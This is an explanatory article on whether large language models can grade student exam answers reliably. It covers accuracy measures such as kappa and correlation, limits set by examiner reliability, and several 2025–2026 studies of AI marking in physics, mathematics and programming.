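# Can AI reliably grade student answers, and does grading ability follow problem-solving ability?

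## How does an AI system grade an answer, and how is its accuracy measured?

Automated grading is the use of software to mark student work and, often, to write comments on it. Multiple-choice sheets are easy to grade because the software only has to match each response to an answer key. Written answers are harder because the grader has to work out what the student meant, compare it with what the question required, and decide how much credit a partly right answer deserves. In the last few years, teachers, universities and exam boards have begun to try large language models for this work. A large language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue whatever text it receives. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT. An AI grader is such a model together with its instructions and settings. An examiner is the human who would otherwise do the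 marking, whether a teacher, a teaching assistant or an exam-board marker.

Researchers need a measure of grading accuracy to determine whether an AI grader's marks match those of a competent examiner, and whether a model can grade a problem it could not have solved itself. The usual measures can give very different results for the same set of marks.

### One answer, from question to mark

In *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to grade 520 handwritten exam submissions. Most came from India's Physics Olympiad, and a smaller batch came from a university exam in quantum mechanics. One student's answer from the quantum mechanics exam makes a good example.

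The question was about Grover's algorithm, a method for searching with a quantum computer. For three marks, students had to draw the algorithm as a rotation in a plane and describe it mathematically. This student instead drew a circuit-style sketch and explained in words what the two main operations do. The researchers scanned the pages, removed the student's name, and erased any marks or comments from examiners.

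GPT-5.5 read the page images directly. Other systems first convert handwriting into typed text and grade the transcript, so a misread symbol can lose the student a mark. Newer software also carries this risk, and most high-stakes exam answers in England are still on paper. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the exams regulator Ofqual, Williamson warns that language models, unlike other handwriting-recognition software, tend to favour common words and "correct" what looks like a mistake. The grader may then mark an answer the student never wrote.

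The model received the scan, the question, a solution and the mark scheme (American sources call it a rubric). For this question, the scheme offered one mark for a correct diagram with its symbols explained and two for a detailed mathematical description, and left incomplete answers to the grader's discretion. The general instructions were to give partial credit where the scheme allows it, accept valid alternative methods, and not penalise an error again when it carries forward into later steps.

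The AI grader gave the answer 2 out of 3, while the official mark was 0.5. The grader commented that the student had described the two operations correctly, but it took off one mark because the student had not fully explained the geometry.

Every accuracy figure is calculated from gaps like this one of one and a half marks. In this case the researchers could also see where the gap came from. They rewrote the scheme as five separate items (half a mark for correctly labelled axes, half a mark for showing the rotation, and so on) and told the model to go through the script page by page and say where it had found the evidence for each mark. The second run gave the matching mark, 0.5. The researchers wrote the new scheme after inspecting disagreements on these same scripts, so the match is less impressive than it sounds, but it shows how much of a "grading error" can come from the wording of a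 scheme.

A model generates a mark and a comment the same way it generates any other text. It takes the question, scheme, instructions and student's work as one long input and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The software picks a token, appends it, and repeats. Because the mark is generated this way, it may not equal the sum of the marks for the items in the scheme, which is one reason to have the model list its marks item by item. The software usually picks tokens partly at random, so a second run on the same answer can produce a different mark. Williamson cautions that the reasons a model gives in its comment may not reflect the process that produced the mark.

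Mark schemes differ in how much they leave to the examiner's judgement. An objective scheme gives a single right answer. A points-based scheme lists the elements that earn credit, with about one mark for each. Essays usually have a levels-based scheme, which describes the quality of work at each level. The examiner chooses the level whose description fits best, then a mark within its range. Some AI graders must judge correctness without a mark scheme or model answer, which is called blind grading.

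### From counting clauses to following instructions

Ellis Page, an American educational psychologist, argued in 1966 that computers could score essays, and two years later published results from a program called Project Essay Grade. Computing was too expensive for practical use, and Page set the project aside for about two decades. Commercial systems arrived at the end of the 1990s, including IntelliMetric and the Educational Testing Service's e-rater. Their software measured surface features, such as length or the number of subordinate clauses, in essays that people had already marked. A statistical model related these measurements to the marks and was then used to score new essays. The TOEFL English test and the Graduate Record Examination both adopted this kind of scoring. Later systems used neural networks to choose the features. Researchers then took language models already trained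 on general text, such as Google's BERT, and trained them further on marked answers to a particular question. General-purpose models such as GPT-4 can grade without this further training, using a mark scheme and instructions, perhaps with an example or two.

General models that grade from instructions appeal to exam boards because they don't have to be trained on marked answers to the same question. Exam questions in England are almost never reused or tried out beforehand, so on the day there are no such answers from which a dedicated system could learn. But Williamson points out that the older feature-based systems always gave the same answer the same mark, and that a specialist could see how the features added up to it. A general model working from instructions offers neither that consistency nor that transparency.

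The change also explains why people ask whether a grader must be able to solve the problem. A program that counts subordinate clauses uses past marks to predict the mark an examiner would probably give. It doesn't judge whether the answer is right, so it doesn't need to be able to write the essay. A general model working from instructions has no record of past marks. If it also has no model answer, it must rely on its own grasp of the subject to judge whether the answer is correct.

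### Four measures and one table

Suppose an examiner and an AI grader have both marked the same $n$ answers. Let $x_i$ be the examiner's mark for answer $i$ and $y_i$ the AI's mark. The examiner's mark is the reference score used to judge whether the AI's mark is right or wrong.

Exact agreement is the share of answers on which the two marks are identical:

$$\text{exact agreement} = \frac{\text{number of answers with } x_i = y_i}{n}$$

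The mean absolute difference is the average size of the gap, whichever way it points:

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |y_i - x_i|$$

Dropping the absolute-value bars gives the mean difference, which is positive when the AI grader is lenient, meaning it gives higher marks than the examiner on average.

Correlation (Pearson's $r$) captures how closely the two sets of marks rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. With $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ for the two averages:

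$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Quadratic weighted kappa takes more explaining. It starts from the observation that two graders will agree on some answers by luck, and that being two marks out is worse than being one mark out. Let $O_{ab}$ be the number of answers to which the examiner gave mark $a$ and the AI grader mark $b$. Let $E_{ab}$ be the number one would expect in that cell if the AI grader had handed out the same marks at random: the examiner's total for $a$, times the AI total for $b$, divided by $n$. Each disagreement carries a penalty equal to the square of its size. Then

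$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{a,b} (a-b)^2\,O_{ab}}{\sum_{a,b} (a-b)^2\,E_{ab}}$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than luck.

An invented set of 100 answers, each worth 0, 1 or 2 marks, makes the differences visible.

| Examiner's mark | AI gives 0 | AI gives 1 | AI gives 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 4 | 30 | 16 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 26 | 30 |
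| Total | 20 | 38 | 42 | 100 |

The marks agree on the 16 + 30 + 26 = 72 answers along the diagonal, out of 100, so exact agreement is 72%. The marks for the other 28 answers each differ by one, so the mean absolute difference is 0.28. The correlation is 0.75.

The observed penalty for kappa is 28, because there are 28 disagreements, each of size one and with a penalty of 1. The expected penalty is the sum of the penalties that random marking would produce in the six off-diagonal cells. For example, the examiner gave 20 zeros and the AI grader gave 42 twos, so random marking would put 20 × 42 / 100 = 8.4 answers in the top right-hand cell. Each carries a penalty of 4, which makes 33.6. Adding the other five cells brings the total to 107.6, so kappa is 1 − 28/107.6, or about 0.74.

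The same number of errors can produce a lower kappa if the errors are larger. If the four worthless answers that received 1 had received 2 instead, and the four perfect answers that received 1 had received 0, exact agreement would still be 72%, but kappa would fall to 0.55. A grader that gave every answer 1 without reading it would agree with the examiner on half the answers, but its kappa would be zero. When most students get the same mark, a grader can reach high exact agreement just by giving everyone that mark, which is the main argument for using kappa instead of a simple percentage.

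The table also shows that the AI grader is too generous, which exact agreement, correlation and kappa do not reveal. Its average mark is 1.22 and the examiner's is 1.10, a difference of 0.12. Of the 28 disagreements, 20 favour the student, and in 16 of those the AI gave full marks to a half-right answer. Over a paper of 25 such questions, the average student would gain three marks out of 50. Random errors partly cancel in a paper's total, but consistent generosity does not, however many questions there are.

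Correlation is the measure most easily misread here. Imagine an AI grader that reproduces the examiner's mark for every script on a 100-mark paper and then adds ten (and suppose nobody is close enough to the top for the limit to matter). Every AI mark is $y_i = x_i + 10$, so the AI average is $\bar{x} + 10$, and each script's distance from that average is

$$y_i - \bar{y} = (x_i + 10) - (\bar{x} + 10) = x_i - \bar{x}$$

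The ten-mark difference cancels in the formula for $r$, so the numerator and denominator become the same sum and the correlation is exactly 1. But exact agreement is zero, and the mean absolute difference is ten marks. Halving every mark would also leave the correlation at 1.

Kappa does register the shift, though not always by much. With a little algebra one can rewrite it in terms of the averages, the variances (the variance being the average squared distance from the mean) and the covariance, which is the top line of the correlation formula divided by $n$:

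$$\kappa_w = \frac{2\,\text{cov}(x,y)}{\text{var}(x)+\text{var}(y)+(\bar{y}-\bar{x})^2}$$

In a class whose marks have a standard deviation of 15, the ten-mark error lowers kappa from 1 to 0.82, which many readers would take for good agreement. In a class with a standard deviation of 5, the same error lowers it to 0.33. Nobody can safely compare kappas from different exams, therefore, without knowing how spread out the marks were on each.

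The right measure depends on what the marks are for. An Olympiad that has to pick its five best students needs them ranked correctly, so a grader that gave everyone ten extra marks would do no harm. Pathak and colleagues accordingly checked how many of the examiners' top candidates were also among the AI grader's top candidates, and reported correlations and mean differences as well. In a course with a fixed pass mark, the same ten marks could pass students who should have failed. A study that reports only a correlation would miss this error, which is what such a course most needs to know about. How good these figures must be before the marks count depends on the stakes.

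Studies are hard to compare when they report errors in different units or measure agreement at different levels. A mean absolute difference of half a mark is large on a two-mark question and negligible on a 100-mark paper, so many researchers convert it to a percentage of the maximum mark. Agreement nearly always looks better on total marks than on single questions, for both human and AI graders, because errors partly cancel when marks are added. For example, if the errors on ten equally weighted questions are independent and each has a standard deviation of 10% of the marks available, the error on the total has a standard deviation of only about 3%.

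### How far examiners agree with each other

All these formulas treat the examiner's mark as correct. That is nearly fair for a question with one right answer, but two experienced examiners can apply the same scheme to an essay and give different marks, and there may be no fact about which mark is correct. Williamson therefore uses the word "accuracy" only for questions with an objectively correct mark. For other questions, one can measure only agreement, usually with a senior examiner whose mark is treated as "definitive" by convention.

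England's exam boards collect a great deal of evidence on marking accuracy by checking their own examiners. Before marking begins, senior examiners choose some answers and decide a definitive mark for each. The boards then mix these "seeds" into the answers that examiners mark on screen, typically as about 5% of the total, without telling them which answers are seeds.

Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira (2016), in *Marking consistency metrics*, analysed the results for Ofqual. In physics, the 2015 data contain about 2.2 million comparisons between an examiner's mark and the definitive one. Nearly 95% were identical, and almost all the rest differed by one mark. The errors were close to symmetrical, with about 60,000 marks too low and 57,000 too high. In English, by contrast, Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* put the chance of agreement on a question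 at 50%.

Physics questions are mostly short, worth six marks or fewer, with fairly objective answers, so closer agreement among physics examiners doesn't show that they are more careful. Across all subjects in the 2016 data, exact agreement dropped steeply as the maximum mark for a question rose, partly because longer questions call for more judgement and no doubt partly because a longer scale has more possible wrong marks.

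Holding the number of marks fixed gives a fairer comparison. The summer 2017 update of *Marking consistency metrics*, also by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, compiled international studies of work worth six marks. Exact agreement ranged from 46% to 75%, and agreement to within one mark from 87% to 98%. Agreement on six-mark questions in seven English exam subjects was broadly similar and hardly changed between 2013 and 2017. An AI grader that gives the same mark as the examiner on 60% of six-mark questions may therefore be doing about as well as another examiner would, although 60% would be very poor on one-line physics questions.

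In the update, Rhead and colleagues also estimated, for each qualification, the chance that a student receives the grade that the definitive marks would have produced. It ranged from 0.96 for one mathematics qualification down to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The second figure caused some alarm, but the chance of landing within one grade of the definitive one was above 0.95 in every qualification. Where grade boundaries are close together, a small difference in marks is enough to change the grade. The comparison is also strict, because it counts any departure from the senior examiner's mark as a miss, even where another mark would have been just as legitimate. However, the estimates could also be too high, because the calculation assumes that machine-marked questions are marked without error and that the seeds are neither easier nor harder to mark than ordinary answers.

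According to Tes' *How many exam grades contain marking errors?*, reviews of marking after the summer 2025 exams found an error in 198,880 of the 513,045 exam components reviewed, or 38.8%. Somebody had chosen to challenge these papers, so the figure is a poor guide to the error rate across all papers.

None of the English data separates good answers from middling ones, which examiners find harder to mark. *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (Tang, Ambrose and Cheng, 2026) reports a small study that looked at this directly. Four experienced physics instructors at an American university independently marked handwritten answers to an exam problem about a stone thrown from a library roof. They marked the first ten answers with a holistic scheme that scored each of six skills from 0 to 3, based on the whole answer. They then marked ten different answers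 with a checklist that tied points to specific steps in each part of the problem.

The measure was the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the answers rather than between the people marking them. It was 0.88 with the holistic scheme and 0.94 with the checklist. For middling answers alone, it was 0.28 with the holistic scheme and 0.89 with the checklist.

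The checklist may have greatly improved agreement, raising the coefficient from 0.28 to 0.89, but the evidence is thin. The 0.28 rests on three answers. The four instructors gave one of them 12, 14, 11 and 9, the next 16, 13, 13 and 12, and the last 16, 16, 14 and 11. Those are substantial disagreements on a scale that stops at 18, but the coefficient is low partly because the three answers were so similar in quality. Their average marks all lie within three marks of each other, so even modest disagreement between instructors can outweigh the differences between answers. One of the strong answers drew marks just as scattered, 15, 17, 15 and 20, but this didn't lower the coefficient for its group, because that group also contained very weak answers and the real differences in quality were huge. (The 20 exceeds the maximum of 18, so it seems to be a clerical error.) The checklist round also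 used a fresh set of answers, which may account for some of the improvement.

Tang and colleagues describe their coefficient as the reliability of the average mark across all raters. Recalculating it from the individual marks in the paper gives 0.88 for one instructor marking alone; the average of the four would reach about 0.97. The distinction matters when estimating how closely an AI grader could match a reference score.

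### The ceiling that human error sets

If the reference score contains error, even a flawless grader will sometimes disagree with it. A standard result from test theory gives the size of this effect on correlations.

Each mark can be treated as a true value plus random error. The true value is the average mark an answer would get if the same kind of marker graded it repeatedly, with no memory of earlier gradings. The reliability of a set of marks is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the observed marks. A reliability of 0.70 means that 70% of the variance in the observed marks reflects real differences between answers and 30% is random error.

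Random errors that have nothing to do with each other add nothing, on average, to the covariance between the examiner's marks and the AI marks. They do add to the spread of each set. The top of the correlation formula therefore stays as it was while the bottom grows, and the correlation shrinks:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{examiner}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{AI}}}$$

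Suppose an examiner's marks have a reliability of 0.70, which is plausible for essays, and an AI grader's have a reliability of 0.95. If both look for exactly the same qualities, the true correlation between their marks is 1, but the observed correlation will be √(0.70 × 0.95), or about 0.82. Improving the AI grader's judgement could not raise this figure, because the shortfall comes from random error in the marks, mostly the examiner's.

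The formula also shows that an AI grader can agree with examiners better than they agree with each other, a common comparison in this field, purely because it is more consistent. Two examiners of this kind, each with a reliability of 0.70 and exactly the same idea of a good essay, would correlate with each other at only 0.70. An AI grader looking for something slightly different, with a true correlation of 0.90, would correlate with either examiner at 0.90 × 0.82, or about 0.73. Its judgement would still differ from theirs, and that difference would affect the same sorts of students every time. Williamson, drawing on guidance from the Educational Testing Service, makes the related point that a gap between two examiners mostly reflects personal quirks, whereas a gap between an examiner and a machine may also contain a systematic difference.

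Averaging the marks of more examiners raises the highest correlation a study can observe between their marks and an AI grader's. If each examiner has a reliability of 0.70 and their errors are independent, the average of two has a reliability of 0.82 and the average of four has 0.90. For the same AI grader, the highest observable correlation rises from 0.82 with one examiner to 0.93 with four. Using more examiners is expensive, and few studies do it.

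Examiner error also lowers exact agreement and inflates the mean absolute difference, and no comparably simple formula corrects these measures. It affects the plain mean difference least. As long as examiners are too harsh as often as they are too generous, their errors cancel out over a large number of answers, so an estimate of leniency can be sound even when individual reference scores are unreliable.

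All of this assumes that the examiner's errors and the AI grader's errors are unrelated, but they may not be. If both give too much credit to long answers, that shared error raises the correlation and looks like agreement. The same happens if the examiner sees the AI's mark before deciding, because people tend to anchor on a number they have seen. The examiner's marks could also influence the AI, which the Olympiad researchers guarded against by removing the marks from the scans.

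Their reference scores were also better than most. One examiner marked each question, a second checked the marking, and students could query the result before the marks became final. But the second examiner could see the first examiner's marks, so the study doesn't measure how far two independent examiners would have differed on these scripts. Without that figure, the ceiling on the AI's measured accuracy is unknown. Pathak and colleagues propose an independent second marking of a sample of the scripts as the next step.

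## How well does AI marking match examiners in mathematics, science and programming?

The physics study that supplied the Grover example is one of the largest tests of a recent model on difficult science questions. Pathak and colleagues collected 520 submissions, totalling 10,364 scanned pages, from three assessments. In the first, 350 students sat a national Olympiad theory paper that decides who goes on to a selection camp. The second was the camp from a different year, where 26 candidates each sat two theory papers and three experimental ones, and the best five formed India's team for the International Physics Olympiad. The other 40 submissions came from the university exam in quantum mechanics.

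GPT-5.5 graded every submission twice, using the official mark schemes. After the first round, the researchers studied where its marks differed from the official ones and revised its instructions. In the second round, the model worked page by page without seeing its first-round marks, noted the location of the evidence for each mark, and used rewritten schemes for three questions. Those questions carried only about 3.6% of the marks, so they can't account for much of the overall improvement. But the researchers based their revisions on these same scripts, so the second-round figures may overstate the method's accuracy. The first-round figures are probably a better guide to what an examiner would get on a new paper.

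### Total marks and selection decisions

The AI grader's total marks correlated with the official ones at 0.91 to 0.97 in the first round, depending on the assessment, and at 0.93 to 0.96 in the second. The AI grader was lenient in all four first-round comparisons, which count the camp's theory and experimental papers separately. In the second round, the mean absolute difference fell from 7.1% to 4.8% of the available marks on the national paper and from 9.4% to 3.8% in quantum mechanics. Agreement at the camp was already close and changed less.

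In both rounds, the AI grader's top five students at the camp were the five the examiners had chosen, although in a different order. A run with GPT-5.5 Pro, a more intensive version of the model, produced the same five. This is impressive, but it is only one team, and each candidate's result combined five papers, so marking errors had many chances to cancel out.

The national paper was a harder test, with 350 students and one paper each. The AI grader's top ten included three of the examiners' top ten in the first round and seven in the second. The organisers invite roughly forty students to the camp, and the AI grader's top forty included 31 of the examiners' top forty in both rounds. An AI grader working alone would therefore have given about nine of the forty places to different students, and the better instructions did not change that number.

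In quantum mechanics, the marks led to a course grade on a nine-step scale. The AI grader's marks gave the official grade for 26 of the 40 students in the first round and 34 in the second. The other six students in the second round were each one step away from their official grade.

### Why totals agree better than question parts

The three assessments contained 7,058 marked student answers to individual question parts. The AI grader gave exactly the official mark on 63% of them in the first round and 70% in the second. The share of its marks that differed from the official mark by more than one fell from 13% to 7%.

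These results are much weaker than the correlations on total marks suggest, because errors in opposite directions cancel in a total. If the AI grader gives one mark too many on one part of a question and half a mark too few on each of two others, all three parts are marked wrongly but the total is correct.

The paper's figures make it possible to see how much of this cancelling there was. Weighting its results for each kind of question by the number of parts gives a mean absolute difference of 11.6% of a part's marks in the first round and 8.5% in the second. The AI grader's average excess over the examiners was 5.4%, then 2.2%. Write $O$ for the average amount of over-marking, counting zero where the AI grader was correct or too harsh, and $U$ for the average amount of under-marking. Then $O + U$ is the mean absolute difference and $O - U$ is the mean difference, so

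$$O = \frac{\text{mean absolute difference} + \text{mean difference}}{2}$$

The revised instructions reduced over-marking from 8.5% in the first round to 5.3% in the second, but under-marking stayed at 3.1% overall. In the second round, the two kinds of error largely offset each other across the class, so the average mark was only 2.2% too high.

Most of the remaining difficulty was with partial credit. In the second round, the AI grader agreed with the examiner on 80% of the parts given zero and 87% of those given full marks. Where the examiner gave partial credit, the AI grader also did so 86% of the time, but it gave the exact mark on only 32.8% of these parts, up from 24.6% in the first round. When both gave partial credit, they differed by 0.72 marks on average, down from 0.92. The parts on which examiners gave partial credit carried 40% of the available marks.

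It is hard to say how bad 32.8% is. The official marks usually moved in half-mark steps, so there were often several partial marks to choose from, and a second examiner would not always have chosen the same one either.

### Credit for work that looks right

When Pathak and colleagues inspected the larger disagreements, they found that the AI grader was often too lenient. It typically gave about one mark for plausible symbols, tables or diagrams in answers that the examiners considered worthless. It sometimes gave too much credit for a correct-looking final answer that rested on seriously faulty reasoning. It could also read a diagram but miss the feature that mattered, such as the curvature of a line or a required label.

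One camp question asked students to draw an engine cycle on a graph of temperature against entropy. The scheme offered half a mark for the "correct shape", which an examiner who knows the physics can interpret without further detail. The model was given the correct graph, but it often awarded the half mark to sketches that curved the wrong way. The researchers then specified which two branches had to be vertical, how the other two had to curve, and which temperatures had to be highest, lowest and equal. With those instructions, the model stopped giving the half mark in the cases they had identified.

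The AI grader could also find relevant work outside the designated answer space. One student derived an electrostatic energy correctly but lost a factor of two when copying it into the summary box. The AI grader found the correct derivation and gave full marks, as the examiner had. In another script, it found the required sketches several pages from the space provided for them.

The researchers sorted the question parts by the main kind of judgement each required. In the table, differences are percentages of the marks available for each part, and a positive mean difference means leniency.

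| Kind of question | Question parts | Mean difference, first round | Mean difference, second round | Mean absolute difference, first round | Mean absolute difference, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation of a concept | 706 | +13.3 | +4.3 | 16.6 | 10.7 |
| Diagram or sketch | 1,082 | +3.8 | +2.5 | 10.6 | 7.7 |
| Numerical calculation | 1,978 | +4.7 | +0.7 | 11.1 | 7.6 |
| Derivation | 2,876 | +4.8 | +2.3 | 11.4 | 9.1 |
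| Experimental data and graphs | 416 | +3.3 | +4.4 | 9.3 | 6.6 |

The AI grader was least accurate on written explanations in both rounds, and in the first round nearly all of its error on them came from marking too generously. This fits with the other disagreements, because an explanation can contain all the right terms without making the right argument.

The experimental parts have the smallest mean absolute difference in the table, but they also had the lowest exact agreement, 45% in the first round and 56% in the second. Some of them combined several judgements into one mark: whether the table was complete, the graph properly plotted, the slope correctly calculated and the uncertainty sensible. A disagreement about any one of these prevents an exact match but affects only a small share of the marks. When the researchers compared the judgements separately, exact agreement rose to 77%.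 It was still difficult to decide whether the data, the fitted line, the uncertainty and the conclusion supported each other.

### Rewriting the mark scheme for one question

Rewriting the mark scheme for the Grover question as five separate items brought the AI's marks much closer to the official ones. Across all 40 students, exact agreement rose from 15% to 45%, and agreement to within half a mark rose from 35% to 80%. The mean absolute difference fell from 1.1 marks to 0.4 on a question worth three.

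The researchers also rewrote the scheme for an eight-mark question on thermodynamics, stating the physical reason that each option required and limiting the credit for unsupported conclusions. The mean absolute difference fell from 38% of the marks to 17%. This result is less convincing than the Grover figures because the researchers regraded only the 72 answers with large first-round disagreements. Some of those disagreements would have been partly due to chance, so a second run with the old scheme would probably have reduced the difference too.

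### What the confidence flags missed

In the second round, the model also gave a confidence rating for each mark and flagged any that a human should review. An examiner could then check the doubtful marks and accept the rest. At the camp, the model marked 1,724 of the 1,898 question parts with high confidence and without flagging them for review. In 87 of these, its mark differed from the official one by more than one mark.

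That is only 5% of the accepted parts. But the paper's percentages imply that about 147 parts at the camp had differences this large, so the flags missed roughly six in ten of them. Accepting the unflagged marks would have left an average of more than three large differences per candidate across the five exam papers.

The flags were somewhat informative. About 60 of the 174 flagged parts, or roughly one in three, had large differences, so an examiner with limited time could usefully check the flagged parts first. On the national paper, the mean absolute difference was 6% for high-confidence parts and 17% for the others. However, the model was often confident when it was wrong.

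### Short answers

Many exam questions require far less than an Olympiad derivation. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) tested a wide range of them in one exam, a handwritten computer graphics midterm at a Saudi university with answers in a mixture of Arabic and English. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the exam, and AlGhamdi, who taught the course, marked 20 of the scripts for comparison. The correlation between their total marks was 0.97, and Claude was more lenient by 0.68 marks out of 20.

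Exact agreement was 99% on the multiple-choice items, where the model only had to read which option the student had selected. It was 65% on short written answers, 62% on analysis questions, 59% on questions that asked students to evaluate an argument, and 55% on a drawing. Exact agreement on the written items was low even though most were worth one mark or less and so had few possible scores.

Two of the analysis questions asked students to respond to a friend's misleading advice about refresh rates and frame rates. The AI grader tended to give credit for defining hertz and frames per second, even when the student had not addressed the advice. Exact agreement on the two questions was 55% and 60%, close to that on many other items, but quadratic weighted kappa was only 0.26 and 0.15. Pathak and colleagues found the same weakness in the grading of physics explanations.

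These results come from 20 scripts and one examiner. AlGhamdi also reviewed the marks, corrected seven from the AI grader and eleven human ones, and calculated the results from the corrected marks, so the reported agreement is probably higher than it was before the corrections.

*Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026) had a much better reference score. Three instructors independently marked 1,200 short answers in which second-year computer engineering students wrote commands for tasks such as copying files or changing permissions. The instructors agreed very closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.949. Four models from early 2026 graded the same answers with the same mark scheme. The best, Gemini 3.0 Pro, reached 0.888 against the instructors' consensus, and the other three were between 0.844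 and 0.863.

The gap between Gemini and the instructors is much larger in marks than in the correlations of 0.888 and 0.949. Two instructors differed by an average of 0.028 marks on questions worth between 0.25 and 1.25, while Gemini differed from the consensus by 0.100, more than three times as much. Correlations depend on squared errors, so a few large disagreements affect them heavily, and they may not show that one grader is slightly wrong far more often than another.

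Partial credit accounts for at least some of those errors. The instructors usually gave full marks or nothing, and on average gave partial credit to only 293 of the 1,200 answers. Gemini gave it to 421 and GPT-5.2 to 606. The instructions allowed marks in steps of 0.05, which may have encouraged the models to make distinctions that the instructors did not.

Harder questions were not consistently harder to grade. The researchers divided the exam into four levels, from commands that only display information to ones that manage running processes, and students' average marks fell from 64% at the lowest level to 49% at the highest. The researchers conclude that agreement declined systematically with difficulty, but their figures show only slight and uneven changes. From easiest to hardest, Gemini's coefficients were 0.894, 0.888, 0.880 and 0.883. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM 5 did worst at the second-easiest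 level.

An older study shows how a correlation can make grading of short answers look better than it is. In *LLM-as-a-Grader*, Byun, Rajwal and Choi (2025) used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to grade 258 quiz scripts from a computational linguistics course. The correlation with examiners' marks was 0.98 across all the scripts, but ranged from 0.62 to 0.97 within the five quizzes. The combined figure is higher because some quizzes were worth more marks, so both the examiners and the model gave higher totals on them. This raises the correlation whether or not the model can tell a good script from a poor one. GPT-4o gave the same total as the examiner on 55% of scripts and a lower one on 38.8%, even though it was instructed to give full marks for any relevant answer with one or two key ideas.

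### Computer programs

The largest of these comparisons found poor agreement on program code, although code ought to suit an AI grader because a program either does what the question asked or doesn't. Jukiewicz (2025), in *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment*, gave 18 models 6,081 answers from four years of an introductory programming course. The models graded blind, so each had to work out its own solution, compare the student's program with it, and mark the program as correct (1 mark), almost correct (0.5) or incorrect (0). The models were current in August 2025 and are now old.

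The models' intraclass correlations with the teachers' marks ranged from 0.20 to 0.47. Every model was stricter than the teachers. The teachers gave full marks to 63% of the answers and an average mark of 0.73, while GPT-5 gave full marks to 30% and an average mark of 0.41.

This difference in strictness also affects the ranking of the models. Jukiewicz used a version of the coefficient that falls when two graders have different averages, so a generous model had an advantage whether or not it was better at spotting errors. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most generous model, ranked first, ahead of larger and newer models, and GPT-4.1 nano, the strictest, ranked last.

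The models agreed much better with each other than with the teachers. Twelve of the 18 had coefficients above 0.8 when compared with the models' majority verdict. The teachers may have overlooked mistakes or given credit for what a beginner was trying to do, or the models may all have tended to fail programs for minor flaws. The marks alone don't show which explanation is right, though running the programs on test cases would at least have shown which ones worked.

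The models grading the Linux exam had the detailed marking scheme the instructors had used, with accepted solutions and standard deductions. The sharp contrast with that exam therefore doesn't show that programs are harder to grade than commands.

### Handwritten university mathematics

An AI grader can misread handwritten mathematics as well as mark it wrongly. Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, separated these two kinds of error. They collected photographs of 600 answers to five questions in numerical methods and dynamics at the University of Illinois, and compared three models' marking with the instructors' on each item of the mark scheme. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, made the same decision as the instructors on between 89% and 99% of items, depending on the question.

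These figures cannot be compared directly with exact agreement on a whole answer. One dynamics question had seven items, and Gemini agreed with the instructor on 93% of the item decisions. If its errors were independent, all seven decisions would match on $0.93^7$, or about 60%, of the answers. The true share is probably higher, because errors are likely to cluster on badly photographed pages.

Levine and colleagues attribute 87% of Gemini's errors to misreading. That appears to be an unweighted average of the percentages for the five questions. Most of the errors occurred on the two dynamics questions, where misreading accounted for 71% and 75%, so misreading's share of all errors is nearer three quarters. Blurred and rotated photographs caused many of the misreadings. Sometimes the model supplied a correct answer that was not on the page, apparently helped by the reference solution in its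 instructions. Its errors favoured the student by about 2.5 to 1.

*Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study at the University of California, Irvine, found errors in the opposite direction. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, transcribed students' calculus quizzes, then graded the transcripts. Across 3,945 answers, its marks averaged 0.40 points lower than the teaching assistants' marks. Depending on the quiz, 68% to 86% of its marks were within one point of theirs. Agreement within one point is a loose standard when a question is worth only a few points, as at least one of these was.

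More than twenty reviewers then examined 3,851 of the AI grader's evaluations, including the comments, and judged 10.67% of them incorrect. Some of the errors came from bad transcripts. In others, the model took marks off valid methods that the scheme didn't list, or gave credit to answers that followed the familiar steps with faulty reasoning. The reviewers' own marks were within one point of the AI grader's more than 90% of the time, closer than the teaching assistants' had been. The reviewers applied the same scheme as the model, but they had also seen its marks, which may have influenced them.

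A valid method that isn't in the mark scheme is hard to grade because the grader has to check the mathematics. Follow-through marks, which reward correct work after an earlier mistake, require similar checking. One question in a first-year exam at ETH Zürich asked for the determinant of a matrix, which was $2b + 18$, and then for the values of $b$ that make the matrix invertible. The correct answer is every value except −9. A student who made a sign error and wrote $2b - 18$ should go on to exclude 9. That answer is wrong according to the scheme, but it follows correctly from the student's working, so an examiner can give the second mark. To do the same, an AI grader has to rework the problem from the student's mistake instead of comparing each line with the solution.

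In *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025) had GPT-5 grade 342 scripts and found that it generally could not award follow-through marks. The AI grader's total marks explained 85% of the variation in the examiners' totals, a correlation of about 0.92. Agreement rose to 95% only when examiners marked about 70% of the items themselves. In the Olympiad study, GPT-5.5 had explicit instructions about carried-forward errors and could recognise an earlier mistake, but it still sometimes applied the rule differently from the examiners. In the Linux study, some students gave a file a different name from the one in the solution and then used that name consistently in later answers. The models graded each answer in isolation, so they took marks off every time.

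*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) reports the weakest results for recent models. Six model configurations, including two versions of GPT-5.5, graded 28 students' answers to seven discrete mathematics questions, some of which required proofs. The highest correlation with the examiners' total marks was 0.58. With so few students, the true figure could plausibly lie between about 0.26 and 0.78, but even 0.78 is well below 0.91, the lowest correlation in the Olympiad study.

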